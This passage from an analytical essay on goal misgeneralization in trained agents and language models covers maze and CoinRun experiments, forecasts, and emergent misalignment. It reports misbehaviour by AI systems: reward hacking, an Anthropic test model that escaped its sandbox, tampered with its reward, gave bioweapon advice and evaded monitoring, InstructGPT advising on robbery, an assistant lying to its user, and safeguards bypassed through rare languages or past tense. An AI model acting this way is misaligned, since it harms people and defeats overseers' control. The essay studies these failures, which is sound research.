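A commenter under the post suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more than the number of solutions of each kind. Tree Gridworld fits this, since its agent learned to chop before it learned to hold back. If the commenter is right, predicting the learned goal would require knowing which rule the network can learn first from its random starting point. That might be a simple rule, but it also depends on what the agent encounters early on.

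### Guaranteed in kind

A critic can grant all of this and still say that the agent was bound to learn some wrong goal. Chance may decide whether an agent relies on red or green, and the two heads may settle on different features of the level, but every one of these is a proxy. On this view, finding out which proxy an agent learned doesn't show that it could have learned the intended goal.

The colour experiments would not have made every agent fail if the designers had fixed their goal beforehand. If they had written down "lines of any colour", many of the 100 agents would have passed the test with the green line and others would have failed, all after the same training. If they had written down "yellow things", the first group would have failed and the second would have passed.

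The critic still has part of a case, because an agent may pass for the wrong reason. An agent that chooses the green line because it relies on the green grid might well ignore a red line. So a tester who studied each agent before picking the objects could probably make nearly every agent fail. But the tester would first have to find out what each agent had learned, and the training design doesn't contain that information.

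The objection is stronger for CoinRun. A coin-seeking agent would have succeeded there, but the evidence suggests that training rarely produced one. Runs with different seeds behaved consistently, and the coin had no discernible effect on the value head. It is hard to say how rare coin-seekers are, because an occasional one could easily go unnoticed without a sample of around 500 agents. At about 30 hours a run, training that many would take some 15,000 hours on a graphics processor.

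Even someone sure that the agent would learn a proxy goal could not have told from the reward whether it would stop at the end wall or run through it. This difference matters for preventing the failure. Langosco and colleagues point out that because the policy and value heads can diverge, an agent might misgeneralize even if its value head had learned the true value of every state. Correcting the value head alone might therefore leave the agent running to the right.

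## Whether the learned goal was predicted in advance

Anyone can call a result unsurprising once they know it, so to find out whether people expected the agents to learn the goals they did, we need expectations written down beforehand. A few exist. The Keys and Chests and maze experiments were based on public proposals, and in 2023 several people published forecasts about one of the trained mice.

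### What the proposals predicted

When Matthew Barnett proposed Keys and Chests in 2019, he described the result he expected. Training mazes would have many chests and few keys, so an agent heading for the next key would nearly always pass a chest. He hoped the agent would therefore learn the simple goal of collecting as many keys as possible. The test would use a larger maze with many keys and few chests, where he expected the agent to spend all its time collecting keys and earn no reward. He compared this to our appetite for calories, which helped people when food was scarce but can now harm them.

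Barnett was right about the goal but overstated how much it would hurt the agent's performance. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained went out of its way for keys it could not use, but it also opened chests. Barnett had suggested measuring this by comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones, one that gathers keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible. The chest-opener's score would also have provided the missing figure for how much reward was available in the test mazes.

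One reader of the proposal thought the outcome would depend on what the agent could see. An agent that saw the whole maze would more easily discover the best policy, which is to take the nearest key and then the nearest chest, and that policy still works when keys are plentiful. The reader expected hoarding mainly from an agent that had a memory and saw only the 5 by 5 block of squares around it. Langosco and colleagues' agent had neither the narrow view nor the memory, and it still hoarded keys.

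Evan Hubinger predicted less. In 2019 he published *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a list of ways to study whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers trained it on. One was to train an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then see which one it had learned, which he posed as an open question. Later that year he described a version in which the agent trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the end, then is tested on a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. He listed three possible outcomes: the agent gets lost, goes to the end as intended, or competently goes to the arrow.

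In Hubinger's example, the failure was to chase a visible object when the designers wanted the agent to reach a place. The mouse in Maze I did the reverse, heading for the corner when the designers wanted it to go to the cheese. If an agent in Hubinger's maze had behaved like that mouse, he would have counted it as a success. One reader of his post could not tell whether the arrow or the end was meant to be the goal, which is the same problem as in Maze II. Hubinger did have a general hypothesis, that agents would favour proxies that are faster, simpler or easier to compute than the true goal. But he said that it needed testing, and it did not specify whether an arrow or an end is simpler for a neural network.

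Hubinger also raised the critic's main point before anyone had run the experiments. He warned that if designers deliberately make two rewards identical in training, nobody should be very surprised when the agent learns the wrong one. He thought such a result would still show much of the problem, but he wanted a demonstration in an environment natural enough to show that the failure was not limited to artificial cases. By that standard, CoinRun was a better choice than Maze I.

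One of his expectations now looks wrong. He thought the failure required a network that searches internally for ways to reach an objective, and he was unsure whether existing networks could do this without changes. Rohin Shah disagreed in a comment, arguing that a network could learn rules of thumb that carry over to new situations without any search. The failures then appeared in ordinary networks without memory, and nobody has needed to show that those networks search. This favours Shah's view. The man who doubted it was one of the best-informed people in the field, and he had not taken this result for granted.

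Shah predicted that if only the arrow in the maze moved, the agent would more likely than not keep its skills, whichever goal it pursued. If the maze also grew, he expected the agent to fail altogether. He added that there were so many possible goals that ordinary training would almost inevitably lead to a wrong one, so he was less interested in finding out which. In 2019, then, Shah, who later became a leading author of the experiments, already believed roughly what critics would say about them, that some wrong goal was bound to appear, though he did not claim to know which one.

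### Forecasts about one mouse

The most careful attempt to record expectations concerns a mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right of the maze. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, asked LessWrong readers to forecast how the mouse would behave when the cheese could be anywhere. His team had just finished the first phase of a study of this mouse. They were exploring shard theory, which holds roughly that training gives an agent several drives that different situations activate, rather than one overall goal.

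Turner's team had written down its predictions during the project to guard against hindsight bias. He asked readers to do the same before the results came out. He also promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive, since people tend to assume that any method they read about must have worked. His questions to readers focused on what he called the decision square, the point on the mouse's route from the bottom left where the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner split.

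Six people who replied described the behaviour they expected. All six predicted some pull towards the top right, and most predicted that the mouse would go for the cheese instead when the cheese was near or the maze was small. One person guessed that the mouse would head for the top right unless it came within about five squares of the cheese. Another would have been surprised if the mouse got the cheese more than 30% of the time in the two quadrants away from its usual route. A third was 75% confident that in very large mazes the mouse would reach cheese in the top left or bottom right less than a third of the time.

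Prior knowledge may have influenced two of these forecasts. The person who gave the five-square rule had talked to the team about its results and warned that this might have spoiled the guess. Another said they had studied a related agent, and may have written after the results were out. But the others agree with these two on the main point, so that conclusion does not depend on the doubtful replies.

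In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which it faced a real choice, meaning that its route had a decision square and the cheese was outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. In the rest it usually went to the corner, though in some it went to neither. So the mixture the forecasters expected did appear, and the intended behaviour was more common in this sample.

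The team then tried to predict from the layout which way the mouse would go. They used logistic regression, a method that adds up several measurements, each with its own weight, and turns the total into a probability. Three distances were enough:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

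The mouse was less likely to take the cheese as each distance increased. The regression predicted its choice correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%, so using the three distances removed a little over a third of the errors.

One forecaster estimated, for each of ten such distances, the probability that the mouse would be more likely to take the cheese when that distance was shorter and the others were held constant. The forecaster did this before reading anyone else's answers. The table lists these probabilities beside the accuracy of predictions made from each distance alone.

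| Distance | Forecast that it would matter | Accuracy on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner square, in steps | 92% | 73.2% |
| Cheese to corner square, straight line | 90% | 77.3% |
| Cheese to 5 by 5 region, in steps | 82% | 73.5% |
| Cheese to 5 by 5 region, straight line | 80% | 77.5% |
| Cheese to decision square, in steps | 73% | 75.4% |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 70% | 76.1% |
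| Decision square to 5 by 5 region, in steps | 40% | 70.8% |
| Decision square to 5 by 5 region, straight line | 40% | 70.8% |
| Decision square to corner square, straight line | 35% | 71.2% |
| Decision square to corner square, in steps | 32% | 70.9% |

The six distances that the forecaster thought would matter all beat the 71.4% baseline, and the four that the forecaster doubted fell below it. The forecaster had expressed little confidence in these guesses. However, the question asked whether each distance mattered with the others held constant, which the table did not test. When Mini and colleagues entered all six useful distances together, only the three in their final regression kept the same sign throughout 2,000 random splits of the data. By that standard, the forecaster was right about those three and wrong to give the other three a probability of 80% or more.

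The forecaster who proposed the five-square rule also predicted that straight-line distance would matter and walking distance would not. Both seemed to matter. Mini and colleagues were more confident that walking distance mattered, but straight-line distance to the cheese still predicted the choice after they controlled for the number of steps. This is odd because each maze has exactly one shortest path between any two squares, so a mouse that simply took the quickest route to the cheese would not need a distance that ignores walls.

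The forecasters disagreed far more about what was going on inside the network. Turner asked them to divide 100% between three options: the mouse plans towards a single goal, it has several goals that different situations activate, or it works in some stranger way. They gave the single goal anywhere from 0.5% to 80%, and the stranger option from 5% to 99%. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several context-dependent goals, which one forecaster had given 60% and two others 20% or less. So people who expected much the same behaviour had very different views of what the mouse had learned.

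Part of the evidence for the team's conclusion is that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the location of the cheese. (Channels are grids of numbers that each respond to some feature of the picture.) When the team replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from a maze whose cheese was elsewhere, the mouse's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of mazes. It changed in only 11% when the cheese in the other maze was in the same place. So the network had learned to find the cheese, and a failure to detect it doesn't explain why the mouse is drawn to the corner.

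A commenter under Turner's post pointed out that someone who records only "I expect the mouse to do this" can explain away a wrong prediction and keep the assumption behind it. The commenter suggested also writing down what to expect if that assumption is false. Few of the replies did this, so the replies show what people expected but are a poor guide to which theories of learning did well.

### Is the mixture fragile?

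A critic could dismiss the mouse's divided behaviour as fragile and artificial, because the experimenters chose a 5 by 5 region and a different region might have produced a different balance of goals. The 71.4% also depends on the sample, which included mazes from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares and excluded those without a decision square.

The objection is partly right. Mini and colleagues examined 15 mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese regions of different sizes. The two mice trained with the smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares at all. The mixture therefore appears only when training gives the mouse some practice at finding cheese away from the exact corner, and the experimenters controlled how much practice it got.

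The pattern was fairly stable, however, for regions of 3 by 3 and larger. The team fitted the same regression to each of the 13 remaining mice, using about 550 mazes for each. All 13 were less likely to take the cheese when it was farther from the corner, and when it was more steps from the decision square. Straight-line distance from the decision square had the expected effect in only nine mice, no effect in three, and a slight opposite effect in one. There was only one mouse for each region size, so the effect of the region can't be separated from chance variation between training runs.

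The network also looks fragile in one way, since Mini and colleagues could often send the mouse to a place of their choosing, though not to every place, by changing one of the 32,768 numbers at one point in the network. But this doesn't show that the network's untouched behaviour is an accident. The same three distances predicted that behaviour across thousands of mazes, and nothing in the reward made straight-line distance relevant. The artificial part of the experiment is the situation the designers built, and a critic would have to show that more natural situations don't produce similar mixtures.

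### Many agents, many histories

Turner's exercise covered one mouse and one kind of choice. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, is much broader. The researchers aimed to use a description of an agent's training to predict what it would pursue in situations it had never met.

Their agents learned to reach an object in an 8-by-8 maze. The object was black, red or blue, and it was a cross, a diamond, a plus or a ring, which gives 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which could be any red or black object. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Another 190 agents had training mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward, in at least one stage, for a total of 298 agents.

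For the tests, the researchers added the color green and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which no agent had been trained to pursue. This made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. For each pair, they put each agent in 100 mazes and counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. An agent that had learned to find a red cross might, for example, have to choose between a blue cross and a red ring. Its training reward did not determine which was better, so the tests repeat the choice from Maze II with many more pairs of objects.

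The researchers first checked whether each agent's choices were consistent with one another. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent's chance of preferring A to B depended only on the difference between the two scores. If an agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores would fit. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. So the agents had fairly consistent rankings, even of objects they had never been trained to want.

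The 89.73% figure measures how well some of an agent's choices predict its others. It doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the ranking from the training, because preferences can be consistent without being predictable in advance.

On average, shape mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most of all. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found the opposite, with most of their agents choosing a yellow gem over a red line, and so did Scimeca and colleagues in image classifiers. The 2026 researchers cite other work in which networks of this type favoured shape, so earlier publications could have supported either forecast for these agents. The preference for shape also depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

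Earlier training also affected what the agents valued. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds afterwards. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and interfered with learning to value the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

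### The latent policy gradient model

To explain these patterns, the researchers built a small model that simulates how an agent's preferences change during training. They call the method latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with a list of ten numbers, $w$, because the tests contain ten features (four colours and six shapes). An object is also a list, $\phi$, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. The value that the agent puts on an object is

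$$v = \phi \cdot S w.$$

The matrix $S$ records how readily the network learns about each feature and how much learning about one feature spills over to others. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the chance that the agent reaches it is

$$p = \frac{e^{v}}{1 + e^{v}}.$$

The model then imitates training. It assumes that $w$ changes so as to increase $p + \tau h(p)$, where $h(p)$ is largest when the outcome is uncertain ($p = 0.5$) and $\tau$ sets how far the agent stays short of perfection. Working out the gradient gives the update rule for each step of the simulated training:

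$$w \leftarrow w + (1 - \tau v)\, p(1-p)\, S^{\top}\phi.$$

The last factor, $S^{\top}\phi$, means that training moves the ten numbers only in a direction set by the goal's own features, with easily learned features counting for more. The first factor shrinks as the goal's value rises and reaches zero at $v = 1/\tau$, where learning stops. This explains the crowding out, because an agent that already values red gives a red cross a high value from the start of the second stage and has little left to learn about crosses. A similar rule in psychology, the Rescorla–Wagner model, describes how an animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light added later. When the maze also contains a distractor, the update lowers the value of the distractor's features.

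The researchers fitted $S$, $\tau$ and a common starting value for $w$ once, for all the agents together. That is 57 numbers. With the fitted figures, we can follow an agent trained on a red cross until learning stops:

| Object | Value before training | Value after training on a red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | −1.38 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | −1.19 | 0.57 |
| Red ring | −2.03 | −1.34 |

Training raised the value of both test objects, but it raised the blue cross's value far more. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the model gives the agent a 58% chance of going to the cross, 9% of going to the ring and 33% of reaching neither. It calculates these probabilities from one number for each feature and a few for how features interact, without a picture of the maze.

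The researchers fitted the model to some of the agents, then used it to predict the behavior of agents trained on other sequences. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted frequencies match the observed ones exactly. The last column gives the error of a uniform guess, which assigns the same probability to each object and to neither.

| Agents used for fitting | Agents to predict | Error of the model | Error of equal chances |
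|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the training sequences | The remaining quarter | 0.153 | 0.368 |
| One stage of training | Two stages | 0.185 | 0.378 |
| No distractors | Distractors | 0.154 | 0.366 |

The second row is the hardest test, because the model had to predict the effects of a second stage without having seen any agent go through one. It still halved the error. For comparison, scores that the researchers fitted directly to each agent's own choices had an error of 0.092, which is about the best a model of this general kind could do.

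The model is less impressive when judged by how often it names the object the agent prefers. Excluding cases where the agent reached neither object, it was right 79.03% of the time on the same data the researchers used to fit it. A version that considered only the last goal in an agent's training was right 71.69% of the time. Knowing the agent's full history helped, but much of the ranking follows from the most recent goal. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, although the order clearly mattered for some pairs of goals that shared a feature.

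The researchers used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that their yellow-line agents split by seed, and traced the split to which colour channel an agent relied on. If seeds made as much difference here, some of the remaining error may be due to chance, which no account of the training sequence could remove.

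### Open beforehand, lawful afterwards

The critic could cite these successes as support, arguing that if ten numbers and a short formula can predict what an agent will pursue, the experiment's outcome was probably fixed in advance.

But the researchers could fill in $S$ only by training agents and watching them. Nothing in the reward or the mazes implies that a cross is easier to learn about than a ring, or that agents would favour the colour red over a diamond. Mini and colleagues could predict what their mouse would do because they had already watched it make thousands of choices. People who have studied similar agents can therefore predict a result that the design alone leaves open.

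Regularity does make later experiments less informative. Once the model fits, we learn little from seeing another agent trained on a red cross prefer blue crosses. But the model also makes real tests easier to design. The full model and the version that ignores order give different forecasts for some pairs of goals, so a researcher could write down both forecasts, train the agent, and learn which account of training is better. The early experiments could not do this because their hypotheses, such as "simpler proxies win", didn't assign a probability to any outcome.

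Barnett predicted a particular proxy, and Shah predicted that some wrong goal would emerge. The forecasters under Turner's post, who already knew about the mouse's training and the earlier paper, predicted a mixture and were largely right. People with a theory and the relevant background could predict a good deal about what kind of goal an agent would learn, but they did much worse at predicting how often it would act on that goal and how the network represented it.

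### A surprise in language models

The clearest expressions of surprise in this area concern language models. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026) found that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on a narrow task can make a language model misbehave far outside that task, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), people expect fine-tuning on a narrow task to change how the model does that task and little else.

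That describes the usual expectation, but it was written after the discovery, so it has the same weakness as a critic's claim to have predicted the CoinRun result. Betley and colleagues also surveyed experts about their result. The survey is evidence of surprise only to the extent that the experts made their predictions before they knew the outcome, since people who know a result tend to overestimate how well they would have guessed it. It also matters what the experts were asked to compare, because surprise that broad misbehaviour happens at all is different from surprise at which of several equally rewarded goals a model adopts. The dispute about CoinRun is mostly about the second.

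Later work suggests that no single prediction would have held for every model, and that predicting the result for a particular model would have required knowing a great deal about it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce the effect in 12 openly available models and found it consistently across seeds in only two, mostly at the largest sizes. Another study found the effect under all four pretraining conditions it compared.

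There is also some sign of regularity after the fact. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal activity as they read test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from it how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow task equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere, and found no strong example. This resembles the CoinRun agents that behaved consistently across seeds. In both cases, the training data permitted another outcome, but the learning method didn't seem to reach it.

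Emergent misalignment partly resembles goal misgeneralization. In both cases, training on a narrow range of situations leaves behaviour in other situations undetermined, and the system stays competent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* defines emergent misalignment to include only genuine changes in behaviour, not losses of ability.

These differences matter for judging how surprising the results were. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin follows a rule that one phrase can describe. Emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, and the benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately because a single overall rate can hide different patterns. This makes it harder to say that such a model pursues some other specific goal. The intended goal is also less clear in emergent misalignment. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their agent for what they wanted, whereas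 the benchmark includes its 13 fine-tuning datasets because they bring out misbehaviour, so the training signal in those datasets doesn't correctly specify what the designers wanted.

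## Whether ordinary training leaves the same ambiguity

Researchers chose the training data in all of these experiments, from the mazes to the narrow fine-tuning that makes language models misbehave. Defenders reply that ordinary training also leaves more than one goal consistent with the data, so the toy designs only copy a common condition. If they are right, the researchers' choice matters much less. Langosco and colleagues call their two conditions for the failure "quite weak" for this reason. They compare the problem with human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many children as possible.

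*Goal Misgeneralization* gives the most general version of the reply. Some features of the world stay the same throughout any training run, and a system's goal may come to depend on them without anyone noticing. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to organize Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met her friends in restaurants, so "book what Alice prefers" and "book a restaurant" earned the same reward. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call, but the assistant still recommends the restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Nobody planned for the two goals to earn the same reward, and someone would have had to think of a pandemic to avoid it.

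CoinRun offers some support for the idea that ordinary training leaves the same ambiguity. Its builders varied the layout enormously, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so more variety in layout would not have separated reaching the coin from reaching the end.

Goals that fit the training equally well are too easy to find, though. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features of the world never change during training. They have $2^{20}$ possible combinations, about a million, and training covers only one. For each of the others, we can invent a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it under that combination, such as "book what Alice prefers, but book nothing during a pandemic". It follows from logic alone that all training is ambiguous, just as it does that a skilled agent with the wrong goal will fail. But networks would probably never learn most of these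 invented goals. Defenders need cases in which ordinary training failed to rule out a wrong goal and a network learned it.

### What a natural case requires

A convincing natural case has to meet three criteria:

1. Nobody arranged the tie. The people who designed the training did not make two goals coincide in order to see which one the system would learn. Whoever finds the failure may still have searched for a situation that reveals it.
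2. The reward was correct. Behaviour that earned a high reward in training was behaviour that the designers wanted. Otherwise the failure is reward hacking, as with the boat that circled the lagoon for points.
3. The behaviour was competent but wrong. The system kept its skills in the new situation and used them for something that the designers would have called a mistake before they saw the result.

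Maze I fails the first criterion because the experimenters moved the cheese into the corner. Monster Gridworld fails it too, since the team adjusted the game until the effect appeared. Maze II also has trouble with the third, because the experimenters stipulated its intended goal. CoinRun does better, because its tie was already in the benchmark. But Langosco and colleagues picked it to demonstrate the failure, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training contains such a tie. Shah and colleagues concede that their own designed examples have the same limitation.

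### The agent that follows its partner

Two of their examples came from systems that other people had built for other purposes. One is the Cultural Transmission agent, which has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and can learn the order by following a partner. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) trained the agent by rewarding it for visiting the correct next sphere and penalizing it for visiting a wrong one. The partner was present only some of the time and could disappear partway through an episode, so the agent had to remember the order. When the partner was present, it always took the right route.

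The reward seems to have been correct, since the agent earned nothing just for following its partner. The agent also kept its skills when the partner changed. With a partner that went in a wrong order, it still found its way around the obstacles, and the penalties brought its score well below the 0 or 1 that an idle or random agent would usually have scored. By contrast, when Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure.

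It is harder to say that nobody arranged the ambiguity here, because the original team deliberately made the partner worth following. They wanted an agent that learns from others, and they gave it the extra training task of predicting where its partner was. They also adjusted the game during training to keep its difficulty at a level where following and remembering would help. A version trained on the same range of settings without this schedule showed only half as much cultural transmission.

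They did not do this to produce a failure, and they suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent would follow more selectively. The tie was a by-product of a design with another purpose, which is probably how most ties in real systems arise, so the case meets the first criterion reasonably well. But the agent operates in a simulated world built for research on imitation, and the case is natural only by comparison with the mazes.

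### The answer about the grocery store

The other example that researchers did not have to induce is InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave advice on robbing a grocery store. GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from, responded to the same prompt with a list of similar questions, including one about getting away with murder. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have brought out the ability to give a useful answer. Shah and colleagues speculate that the fine-tuning included few harmful questions. If so, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if the question is harmless" would have received almost the same reward, without anyone arranging it.

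The reward is again the weak point, because OpenAI had told the labellers (the people who scored the answers) to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the advice to a refusal. Under Shah and colleagues' counterfactual test, the advice is goal misgeneralization if the labellers would have preferred a polite refusal, and specification gaming otherwise.

The test is hard to apply if the labellers disagreed, as one of InstructGPT's developers guessed they did. Suppose ten of them compare the advice with a refusal. If six prefer the refusal, the group's scores push the model towards refusing, and its advice on a new question of this kind looks like goal misgeneralization. If only four do, the scores push it towards giving the advice. Two labellers changing their minds would therefore change how the case is classified, even if the model and its answer stayed the same.

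It is also unclear whose judgement counts, since the designers who wanted a harmless model also wrote the instructions that put helpfulness first. Nobody has settled whether the reward was correct, and *Goal Misgeneralization* lists InstructGPT only as a "possible example". Shah expected such cases to become harder to classify as systems grow more complicated, because there will be more labels to analyse and counterfactuals will be harder to evaluate.

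### Questions whose answers nobody can check

InstructGPT's labellers could at least read an answer and judge it. Paul Christiano and colleagues described a harder case, in which an AI system knows things that the people asking it cannot check. They called the problem of getting it to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge". The designers want the system to say what it believes to be true, but it could instead learn to say whatever the evaluators would accept as true. A capable system gets the same reward with either goal on every question that the evaluators judge correctly.

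*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a system that answers weather questions from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. During training, the developers check its answers against the same report, which has no measurements of sunshine, so they cannot reward correct answers about it. The table adds a few invented readings. In the third row, the system has detected that the wind gauge is jammed, but the evaluators have not noticed.

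| Question | What the system has concluded | What the evaluators believe | Do the two goals give the same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, in training | 12 degrees | 12 degrees, from the report | Yes |
| Wind, in training | Strong | Strong, from the report | Yes |
| Wind, after the gauge jams | Strong, judging by the other readings | None, from the report | No |
| Sunshine | Sunny, judging by the other readings | Cloudy, because it rained | No |

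The paper's main theorem applies the reasoning of Lemma 1, its general result about goal misgeneralization, to this problem. If a training method does not favor one robustly capable agent over another, it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluators rather than one that is honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct. Like the lemma, the theorem does not show that this outcome is the more likely one.

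This ambiguity is harder to remove than the one in CoinRun, and that favours the defenders. An experimenter can move the coin in some of the training levels so that the agent learns from the change. Developers can't do the equivalent here, because they don't know the answers to the questions that separate the two goals. Better instruments can sometimes make such answers observable. Astronomers had inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. But Friedl and colleagues think it unlikely that all the facts of interest will ever become observable.

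Evaluators also make mistakes. If they misjudge 10 of 1,000 training answers, an honest system loses reward on those 10 and a system that tells them what they believe does not. The reward then breaks the tie in favor of the second system, and the criterion of a correct reward fails. Something similar has already happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers more correct. The report classes this as goal misspecification, a fault in the goal that the developers set. Eliciting latent knowledge therefore gives defenders a strong argument that natural ties exist, but not yet a clean example of a system that learned the wrong goal from accurate feedback.

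### Cheating in production training

The most detailed accounts of the training of commercial language models come from their developers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems the company found while training its Claude models. Anthropic trains them partly by reinforcement learning in many separate environments, each with a kind of task and a way of scoring it. In April 2026 it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and put the flagged environments back only after fixing them.

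Such environments affect the choice between two goals. Suppose, for example, that a model can solve 70% of its tasks honestly and that 10% of the tasks have a loophole that always earns full marks.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Rewards for "do the task as intended" | Rewards for "get the highest score" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90 | 63 | 63 |
| Has a loophole | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 73 |

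The training distinguishes between the goals, but it favours the wrong one. This is reward hacking rather than goal misgeneralization, which requires a correct reward. If the developers close all ten loopholes, both goals earn 70. The reward is then correct, but training is ambiguous between the goals, as in CoinRun. Better scoring stops rewarding the model for pursuing the score over the intended goal, but it doesn't train the model against pursuing the score. This may be why Anthropic also uses training environments aimed at good conduct, which it found can substantially reduce reward hacking.

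To study the effects of exploitable training environments, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that its models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its restricted computing environment and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give advice on building bioweapons in order to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

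This experiment is not a natural case, since Anthropic picked the 80 environments for their flaws and rewarded cheating. It does raise the question of which goal the model learned, because the reward fitted "exploit loopholes in tasks like these", "get a high score by any means" and "cause harm whenever possible" about equally well. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that the model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or gave no chance to earn a high reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current episode. These results fit a goal of getting a high score better than a general goal of causing harm.

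After similar training, the models in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* often exploited loopholes but, unlike those in earlier work, did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers say this fits models that learned to seek apparent success, but also models whose cheating spread only to tasks like those in training. So training with a faulty reward can also fail to distinguish between goals, and the learner still has some influence on how the misbehaviour spreads.

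One incident in ordinary training comes closer to goal misgeneralization. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company traced the habit to environments whose prompts did mention one. It discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

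Nobody arranged for the notes to spread beyond the environments where training encouraged them. Whether the reward was correct depends on what the notes did in those environments, where they might have been a reasonable courtesy or a way to win over the grader. Anthropic counts the notes among the signs of reward hacking, but it also calls their spread an "undesirable generalization". The harm was slight, and a habit of leaving notes for an absent reviewer is weak evidence of a goal.

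### Training that covered only conversations

Anthropic attributes a more serious failure to a gap in its training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* concerns "agentic misalignment", meaning harmful behaviour by tool-using models in tests that tempted them to misbehave. The company mainly considered whether its fine-tuning had accidentally encouraged the behaviour through faulty rewards, or whether the behaviour came from the pretrained model (the model before fine-tuning) and fine-tuning had not discouraged it enough. It also considered whether the behaviour had spread from other parts of training, such as those meant to make the model more capable.

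Anthropic now thinks that the gap was largely responsible. When it trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of their training in good conduct consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for conversation. Tools changed the situation roughly as moving the coin did in CoinRun. In training, a model could earn nearly the same reward by behaving well in general or by behaving well only in conversations, and the difference did not matter until the model could use tools.

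Of the language model cases, this one best supports the defenders' reply. Nobody arranged the tie, and the developer considered a faulty reward as an explanation but judged it the less likely one. The models were also capable enough to misbehave effectively.

It is much less clear what goal the models were pursuing. "Behave well in conversations" does not specify what a model does elsewhere, and Anthropic says the models reverted to behaviour left over from pretraining. Shah and colleagues required that some non-trivial goal describe the new behaviour, and "whatever the pretrained model would do" hardly counts as one. A critic could say that training did not cover these situations and that the word "goal" adds nothing to that explanation.

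Anthropic also reports that later changes to its training lowered the rate of misbehaviour in tests not included in that training. This fits the gap explanation, but it doesn't rule out faulty rewards, since the new training could have corrected misbehaviour from either cause.

Safety training has other similar gaps. Bengio and colleagues note that people can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in its training data or by putting a harmful request in the past tense. If nearly all the training requests were in common languages and the present tense, a model that refused harmful requests would earn almost the same reward as one that refused only those worded in familiar ways.

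A model that gives a useful answer to a harmful request in the uncommon language has evidently understood the question. This weakens the objection that the model failed to recognize the request as harmful, which would be a failure of capability. Bengio and colleagues present these cases as safeguards that fail to generalize and don't call them goal misgeneralization.

### How the cases compare

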